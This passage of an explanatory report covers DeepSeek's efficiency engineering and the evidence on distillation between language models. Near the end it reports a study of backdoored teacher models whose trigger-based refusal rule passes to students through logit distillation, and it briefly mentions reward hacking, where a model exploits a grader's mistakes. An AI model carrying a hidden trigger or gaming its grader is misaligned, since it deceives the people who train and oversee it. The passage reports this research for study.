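The computation was cheap mainly because V3 uses only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token. A language model is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token uses all of the feed-forward parameters.

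V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the feed-forward part of a layer into many small networks called experts. In most of V3's layers, a token represented by the list of numbers *h* goes through four steps:

1. A small network called a router scores 256 experts for their suitability to this token.
2. The model selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. The selected experts process the token, as does one shared expert that handles every token.
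4. The layer adds the results together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

In symbols, with *S* for the shared expert, *E*ᵢ for the selected experts and *g*ᵢ for their weights:

h′ = h + S(h) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

V3 can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters while doing only as much computation as a 37-billion-parameter model. But a router may keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but the penalty can interfere with learning. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses. It lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

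Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion operations per token with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B and 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B. They describe the saving as an order of magnitude, which is true relative to Llama, but the Qwen model uses only 1.6 times as many operations as V3.

Llama's pretraining took 11.6 times as many GPU hours as V3's. Llama needed 9.8 times as much computation per token, on almost the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also got about 1.17 times as much computation out of each GPU hour, and multiplying these factors gives roughly the observed difference. Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic for each token. But this comparison understates the importance of DeepSeek's other engineering, because a mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a dense model. Tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and the H800's connections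 are slow.

### A smaller memory for earlier tokens

DeepSeek's next saving, multi-head latent attention, mostly reduces the cost of running the model. In ordinary attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The model keeps the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, the cache takes up a lot of memory, and reading it can take longer than the arithmetic.

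DeepSeek's method compresses the information from which a layer computes the keys and values:

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

The matrices *W* are parameters that the model learns in training. The model can recover the keys and values of all the heads from the short list *c*, so it stores only *c* and a few numbers that record the token's position. For V3 this comes to 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes 70,272 bytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096 bytes and Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327,680, even though both save memory by sharing keys and values among heads. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache fills 9 of the 80 gigabytes on an H800, while Llama's would fill 66.

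A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users at once, which lowers the cost per answer. It also makes RL cheaper. Zhao and colleagues identify the speed of generating attempts as a critical bottleneck in RL. The more cheaply DeepSeek can generate and check its own attempts, the less money it saves by collecting another model's solutions.

### Smaller numbers and less waiting

DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number where most developers used 16. This halves the memory for the weights and in principle lets the chip do twice as many multiplications per second. The disadvantage is coarse rounding. DeepSeek's version has only eight steps between 1 and 2, so rounding can change a value by up to 6%.

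Most of these errors cancel out, but two kinds need special treatment. The first can occur when a single very large value forces the program to shrink a whole group of numbers so far that the small ones become zero. DeepSeek limits the damage by scaling numbers in small groups of 128 for the values passing through the model and 128 × 128 for the weights. The second occurs because Nvidia's chips lose precision when they add up many 8-bit products, so DeepSeek regularly moves the running totals to a more precise format. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training, but Zhao and colleagues say no open large model had used it before V3.

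DeepSeek also saved money by reducing the time chips spent waiting for data. It reported that V3's chips would need about as long to exchange data as to compute, so doing one after the other would waste about half the time. Its scheduling program, DualPipe, has the chips compute on one batch while they send and receive data for another. This overlap can nearly halve the total time, but the gain is smaller in practice because up to 20 of each chip's processing units have to manage the communication.

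DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network. It spread the experts in each layer over eight servers and restricted each token to experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server that holds one of its experts, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right chips. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. Sending tokens to their experts in 8-bit format halves that part of the traffic again. The network was also cheap to build. Based on the costs that Zhao and colleagues list, its design costs about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

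Multi-token prediction, an idea that DeepSeek adapted from published research, speeds up the finished model. A small extra module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess while it computes the following step. If the guess is right, the model produces two tokens in one step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of guesses are right and that generation is 1.8 times as fast. This shortens the wait for a single user but slightly reduces the total number of tokens a busy server can produce. In training, the extra prediction gives the model a second target at each position, which DeepSeek says improves its performance.

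### Sparse attention and V4

Attention becomes expensive in long texts because each token looks back at all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek reduced this cost by having each token look back at no more than 2,048 others. A small component called the lightning indexer chooses them by computing a score for each earlier token *s* from the standpoint of the current token *t*:

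I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s))

Here *q* and *k* are short queries and keys that the indexer computes for itself, and *w* is the weight of each of its heads. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention handles one sixty-fourth as many tokens as before. The indexer still has to process all of them, but *IndexCache* (2026) describes it as using about a tenth as much compute per operation as the main attention. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that in sufficiently long texts the indexer uses the largest share of compute.

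DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. It first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to reproduce the model's pattern of attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The first step is a form of distillation, in which one part of a model is trained to imitate another. It requires the model's internal attention weights, which no API provides. The second step used 6.4% as many tokens as V3's pretraining. At V3's cost per token, that would be about $340,000, but the actual cost was probably higher because the texts were long. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance, and in an outside test of long-text reasoning the new version scored four points higher than the old one.

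DeepSeek also spent more on post-training for V3.2, budgeting over 10% of the cost of pretraining. If DeepSeek meant V3's original pretraining, this is more than $530,000, compared with $10,000 for V3's post-training and $294,000 for R1. As this share grows, DeepSeek could save more by using a teacher model to shorten post-training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two successors to V3, one larger than it (V4-Pro) and one smaller (V4-Flash). Both keep V3's mixture of experts and multi-token prediction. Six operations per parameter per token is a rough estimate of the computation used to pretrain them.

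| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

At V3's cost per operation, pretraining would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $4 million for V4-Flash. DeepSeek says the V4-Flash base model outperforms the V3.2 base model on most of its tests, though by this estimate pretraining V4-Flash took three quarters as much computation as pretraining V3.

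V4 needs less computation and memory for long texts because it combines two kinds of attention. One merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then selects the most relevant merged entries, much as V3.2 selects tokens. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. With a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. V4 also stores most of its experts' weights in 4 bits per number. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a published method of adjusting parameters that reaches a given level of performance in fewer steps. It also changed the connections between layers to keep training stable.

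### What customers pay

DeepSeek's low prices depend on these running costs and on its profit margin. From February 2025 it charged $0.27 per million input tokens for V3, according to Willison, while OpenAI charged $2.50 for GPT-4o. For R1 it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Running costs cannot explain all of the 27-fold difference between R1 and o1, because OpenAI's price also had to help pay for its research and could include a premium for having the first model of its kind.

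*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives an idea of what V4 costs to use. It itemises the costs of a project in which AI agents worked for about a month on computer models of cells. At list prices, the agents' use of V4 Pro cost $3,225 and their use of V4.1 Flash cost $114. Together, these cost less than the GPU time for the project's experiments, which came to $4,040 at $2 an hour.

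### How much outsiders have confirmed

Anyone can use the published weights to check the number of experts, the parameters in use and the size of the cache. Zhao and colleagues cite KTransformers, a program by outside developers that runs the complete V3 model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would be far too slow on such a machine.

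Other researchers have rebuilt part of DeepSeek's sparse attention. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding the lightning indexer to four of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers left the models' other weights unchanged and did not use DeepSeek's compressed cache, so they tested the mechanism alone, not the full system's savings. *IndexCache* and *LongCat Sparse Attention* take DeepSeek's method as established and try to make the indexer more efficient, the first by reusing its choices in several layers.

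The training costs are harder to confirm. DeepSeek has published its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, so other companies can measure how fast these run. Nvidia has since built support for finely scaled low-precision numbers into its Blackwell chips. But a complete check would require repeating V3's pretraining, which would cost around $5 million, and even that would not reproduce the same model without DeepSeek's data. Interconnects judged that only three to five other labs had done this kind of optimisation well, and that others could reproduce it. Those labs presumably include some of DeepSeek's American competitors. If so, the engineering impressed outsiders partly because DeepSeek described it publicly.

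### Ordinary progress

The cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling before DeepSeek released V3, as developers everywhere improved their methods and chips. Suppose that an American model released in mid-2024 cost $30 million to train, in line with the "tens of millions" reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An equally good model six months later, when V3 came out, should cost about $17 million if costs fall threefold a year, or $12 million if they fall sixfold. V3's $5.6 million is less than a fifth of the original $30 million, but about a third to a half of these adjusted figures. DeepSeek's own engineering, the assumed rent of $2 an hour and any help from distillation together have to explain only this smaller gap.

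Prices to users were falling too. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for the more capable GPT-4o in August 2024, a twelvefold fall in 17 months. If that trend had continued, a comparable model would have cost about $1 in February 2025. DeepSeek charged $0.27 for V3, about a quarter of that projected price and a ninth of GPT-4o's.

### What distillation could still have contributed

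Distillation cannot explain the savings from V3's architecture and systems. ChatGPT's replies do not reveal how OpenAI divides a model into experts, compresses its cache or schedules communication between chips, and training on them does not change how much computation V3 needs per token. DeepSeek's engineers could have asked an American model to help them write code, but using a model as an assistant is not distillation.

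The engineering explains why DeepSeek could perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for about $5 million, but it does not fully explain why that much computation was enough to match GPT-4o. A model's quality also depends on its training data, which an American teacher model could have improved.

Buying a large part of the pretraining data would have been too expensive. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million tokens, 1% of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have cost $1.5 million, and all of them $148 million, about 28 times the cost of the computing. DeepSeek could easily have afforded the much smaller amount of text used in post-training.

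A small purchase could still have influenced pretraining indirectly. A lab can have a teacher model grade a few hundred thousand web pages for quality, train a small model to predict the grades, and use that model to filter trillions of tokens. If better filtering had let DeepSeek reach the same performance with 20% fewer tokens, a purchase of perhaps a few thousand dollars would have saved about $1.1 million in pretraining. But open-weight models can grade web pages too, so an American teacher model would account for at most part of that saving.

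## Experiments: what transfers and what does not

Teacher text for post-training was affordable, so the benefit of distillation depends on how much a student model learns from that text. Early experiments suggested that students learn little beyond style. Results improved greatly once the text included the teacher's reasoning.

### Imitating ChatGPT's answers

By early 2023 several teams had trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They collected their main dataset without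 sending OpenAI any requests, because users had already posted the text online, including about 50,000 usable conversations on one sharing site.

About 70 paid raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. More imitation data didn't help. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. In one example, an imitation model explained a technical method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

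Moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues argued that an imitation dataset, perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining dataset, could not supply all the knowledge that ChatGPT had and a weaker base model lacked. They concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models.

Imitating a single skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in a test of factual knowledge. Training on these examples greatly improved a model's score on that test and brought it close to ChatGPT's. They also thought a developer with a strong enough base model could use imitation data in place of expensive human-written examples. DeepSeek had such a base model by late 2024 in V3, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

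### Learning from reasoning traces

The ChatGPT of 2023 usually gave short answers, which showed a student model little about how to work through a hard problem. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working, including false starts and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of how much a student could learn from this text. DeepSeek used SFT to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no RL afterwards.

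The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME 2024 has 30 competition math problems, and MATH-500 has 500 mostly easier ones. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
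| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 7.2 points below R1 on AIME, a gap of about two problems. Scores fell slightly between 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, then much faster in smaller models. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it solved about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o and did far worse on science, where guessing would score about 25%. A student's mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to its general ability.

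### Distillation and RL on the same base model

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the model distilled from R1.

Hu, Lu and colleagues used the same base model to test how few examples a student needs. They published the study as *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) and revised it as *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026). The team had R1 solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each, trained the model on the solutions, and then compared it with three published models that other teams had trained from the same base by RL alone.

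| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Amount of data | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.8 | 34.9 |
| RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 8,000 problems | 27.3 | 48.4 |
| RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 problems | 41.9 | 57.7 |
| RL (DeepSeek) | over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 problems | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| SFT on R1's solutions (Hu and colleagues) | 920 examples | 61.2 | 60.0 |
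| SFT on R1's output (DeepSeek) | about 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek tested the two models it had trained and Hu and colleagues tested the others, so small differences may come from the test settings, but the overall pattern is clear. The first 920 examples raised the AIME score by 44 points, while using 870 times as many raised it by only 11 more. On GPQA, the larger dataset added two points. If R1's solutions averaged 5,000 to 14,000 tokens, the smaller dataset contained 5 to 13 million tokens.

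The 920 training problems came from earlier years of the AIME, which must have helped on AIME 2024. But the student also improved by 25 points on science questions, and its score rose from 1.9% to 34.6% on HMMT, another mathematics contest. RL sometimes had narrower effects. The DAPO model had trained on problems with whole-number answers. It scored 68.0% on MATH-500, where answers take other forms, which was slightly below its base model. The distilled student scored 93.8%.

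About 15% of R1's solutions were wrong, and the researchers left them in the training data. The student therefore seems to have learned a way of working as well as particular answers. On AIME 2024, the base model wrote an average of 1,148 tokens per problem and the student wrote 13,975. Like R1, the student often used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which the base model and the DAPO model rarely used. When Hu and colleagues prevented the student from using these words, its score fell somewhat, but it still questioned its work or changed its approach in other ways. They concluded that it had learned the habits of trying several approaches and monitoring its own progress. If the base model already had most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, this would explain why so few examples were enough.

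The comparison leaves out the cost of the RL that produced R1. This is reasonable when judging what a company gains from a rival's model, but the comparison does not show that distillation can replace RL altogether. DeepSeek also expected that further RL would substantially improve its distilled models.

### Small students and strong teachers

Long reasoning traces can be a poor choice for very small students. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either long traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. In another, they came from either a 72-billion-parameter or a 3-billion-parameter teacher. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics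 tests:

| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, while larger ones did better with long traces, by 13.7 points at 32 billion parameters. The smallest students also learned more from the weaker teacher. Llama students showed much the same pattern, though the advantage of long traces was only 3.8 points at 70 billion parameters.

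A lab can partly work around this limit. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 when Li and colleagues trained it on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short solutions, better than with either kind alone. Prior knowledge also helped. A small model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student may have done well with long traces because it started from a mathematics model and had about a hundred times as many examples.

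The capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in logit distillation is a limit of the same kind. They trained students on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's loss, the average of −log *p* on new text. Simplified, it is

L = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *A*, *B*, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. The second term is the part of the teacher's ability that the student fails to reproduce, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. But the factor *g* grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and beyond a certain point the increase is larger than the decrease.

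The formula fitted the results to within about 1%. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected the teacher's loss. An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), had proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat that rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the best balance of size and training data. They also found that distillation still helped larger students at training budgets where ordinary training had already matched it for smaller ones.

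### New abilities or better odds

Distillation would be especially valuable if it could teach a model things that RL could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) examined this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This measures how reliable the model is when *k* = 1, and how many problems it can solve at all when *k* is large.

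Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average success rate is 5.5%, but given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In a separate training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the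 share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every *k* the researchers tried, and they concluded that distillation had given it new ways of reasoning. Some of the base models' correct answers after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that a base model had rarely solved, 24 had at least one valid solution.

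Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger RL runs would overcome this limit, and other researchers question whether it is inherent in RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model if the training problems are matched to the limits of what the model can already solve. It also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL had this effect.

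Researchers also disagree about what distillation adds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared a base model with two student models. One was the public model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples. The other was trained only on a teacher's answers to questions that the base model could already sometimes answer correctly, so its training data contained the teacher's reasoning patterns but little new knowledge. The paper concludes that a teacher must supply new knowledge, not just reasoning patterns, to widen the range of problems a student can solve.

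This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' result. Their student trained on 920 solutions, which cannot contain much new knowledge, yet it solved 65.0% of HMMT problems within eight attempts, compared with 10.0% for its base model. But eight attempts are too few to show which problems a model can solve, and the base model might have solved many of the same ones in several hundred. Both findings could be right if a few traces mostly make a student use what it already knows, while a large dataset also fills gaps in its knowledge.

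How much a teacher can add therefore depends on the student's base model. R1's reasoning was new to a 7-billion-parameter model, but R1 itself began as V3's base model. If RL mostly brings out what a base model can already do, V3's base had less to gain from an outside teacher than these students did.

### Broad knowledge and work with many steps

Most of these tests use short, self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that distilled models may do better on such tests than they do in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI assumes are distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Ordinary users may barely notice the difference, since human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

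Experiments with small students also suggest that distillation transfers factual knowledge poorly. Gudibande and colleagues improved factual recall only with data aimed at one kind of question, and Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation transferred skills much better than facts. Because a model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, a company can't easily make up for a weak base model by collecting a rival's answers. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match the full range of abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

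Agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions and responds to the results, are probably harder to learn from another model's text. R1's scores suggest that skill at contest problems carries over only partly to such tasks. R1 beat V3 by 40.6 points on AIME 2024, but by only 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the smaller gain to how slow it is to test software changes, which had kept DeepSeek from applying RL to such work on a large scale. The paper does not report software engineering scores for the distilled students.

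A student model would need records of a teacher doing agentic work to learn it by distillation, and the student's errors could still compound. Epoch AI argues that companies with little computing power will still have to build practice environments and run large-scale RL in them. Zhong and colleagues trained a small student on household tasks, and it surpassed its teacher, but they used on-policy distillation, which normally requires more than a closed API provides.

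### Behaviour that comes along with the skill

A student can also pick up a teacher's tendencies from text unrelated to those tendencies. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In tests where a model had to choose between completing its job and avoiding a risk of harm to people, one version avoided the harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. The two answered knowledge questions about equally well. Both then answered thousands of science and technical questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train students built from other base models.

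The students became better at such questions, but their choices about harm also moved towards those of their teachers. One 7-billion-parameter student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For an 8-billion-parameter student from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 52% and 28%. Much of the influence came from a few ordinary words, at the roughly 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, the gap in harm avoidance fell from 27.7 points to 19.6 for the first student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite student.

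The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a model from the French company Mistral, and the Granite student then showed almost no difference. The teachers' attitudes to harm also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. A model that shares some tendency with an American one might therefore have learned from it, but the lack of a shared tendency doesn't rule that out.

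Some traits hardly pass through text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a particular trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers refused 1.1% on average, about the same as before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the same prompts, a method called logit distillation, refused 57.5% on average, although they had never been shown the trigger causing a refusal. Full probabilities evidently contain traces of a rule that rarely or never shows in the text.

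The same researchers trained other teachers on questions from standard tests or on similar practice questions, then had them answer unrelated prompts. After training on these answers, one student with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on a school science test. Answers from a teacher without this training produced no such gain. A student's test score can therefore rise because its teacher was trained for the test. But the teachers and students came from the same model families. Earlier research found that traits pass through unrelated text only when teacher and student share a base model, and DeepSeek's models do not share one with OpenAI's.

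Distillation can also fail to transfer good behaviour. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out that a student may match its teacher on ordinary tasks and still be less truthful or have worse ethical judgment, because the training text has few relevant examples. They worked with students of at most 1.2 billion parameters. A small correction after distillation improved one group of students by 5% to 9% on a measure of ethical judgment and by 2% to 5% on truthfulness, with little effect on their other abilities. A company can therefore repair some of this damage without repeating the distillation.

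### Students that caught up with their teachers

None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 on any of the tests when each model had one attempt per problem. The gap nearly disappeared on AIME 2024 when a student answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. The 70-billion-parameter student then scored 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3%, one problem fewer. Voting helped GPT-4o less, raising its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On this test, the students could solve almost as many problems as R1 but did so less reliably.

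In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, some student models achieved a lower loss than their teachers, because a student could be larger than its teacher or train on more text. Similarly, a company with a strong base model of its own may be able to learn particular skills from a rival's model without inheriting that model's overall limits, especially if it continues training with RL.

### What carries over to DeepSeek

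V3 has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the largest Qwen student in DeepSeek's test, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. The smaller students' lag behind R1 therefore doesn't mean that V3 would lag behind a teacher in the same way. A much stronger teacher is hard to imitate, but V3 was roughly as good as GPT-4o, so the gap between them would have been small.

A large base model also needs a teacher less. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but RL worked well on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. According to DeepSeek, V3's base model reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 through RL alone, higher than any distilled student. The 26-point advantage of distillation over RL at 32 billion parameters therefore probably overstates what an outside teacher could have added to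 a model of V3's size.

The students in these experiments also learned from full reasoning traces, which OpenAI did not sell. R1 and QwQ show their traces, while OpenAI hid o1's, and GPT-4o was not a reasoning model. In the closest comparison, by Li and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.0 when trained on long traces and 59.3 when trained on short solutions. Part of that difference may come from the stronger teacher that wrote the long traces. Even without traces, OpenAI's models could have taught V3 to follow instructions and present its answers well, which even the small students of 2023 learned easily. OpenAI's models could also have supplied final answers for checking attempts in RL.

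Since 920 traces were enough to greatly improve a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek would not have needed many to give its RL a head start. If it extracted a few thousand from o1 with clever prompts, they could have helped far more than one would expect from so few. But DeepSeek had other sources of traces. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released with open weights in late 2024, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and showed all its working, and DeepSeek's own RL experiments also produced long traces.

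After January 2025, DeepSeek could use R1 as a teacher, with access to its full traces and probabilities. An American model was then worth copying mainly for tasks R1 did poorly. *DeepSeek-R1* lists several, including software engineering and the use of tools such as search engines. The published experiments also provide the least evidence about how well distillation works for these tasks.

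## How DeepSeek says it trained its models to reason

DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason mainly by attempting problems itself and did not copy its reasoning from OpenAI's models. Its papers describe the training in enough detail to identify where outside text could have entered, and the scores after each stage indicate how much that text could have mattered.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company trained V3's base model by RL alone, without showing it any examples of reasoning. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning, then its answer, and to mark where each began and ended. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format.

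DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided using another AI model to grade the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

A teacher model has little role in this method, because the developer supplies problems and a way to check the answers, and the model being trained writes all the reasoning itself. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

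### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek used its own RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method in February, seven months before OpenAI released o1. In that paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek was therefore already using RL to improve mathematical reasoning before it could have copied o1, though with much smaller gains.

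An RL program needs to know whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The usual method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO saves this expense by comparing each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

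Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three attempts had been correct, each would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a routine one. If all four attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

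Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ) − βD

*G* is the number of attempts in the group. The ratio ρᵢ is the adjusted model's probability of writing attempt *i*, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the attempt was made. Increasing *J* makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, so changing a probability by more than that at once does not increase *J* further. *D* is the reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation also uses, but here it compares the model with a recent copy of itself. This term is meant to keep the model from drifting too quickly, and DeepSeek gave it a small weight, β = 0.001. None of these quantities requires text or probabilities from another company's model.

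### What R1-Zero achieved

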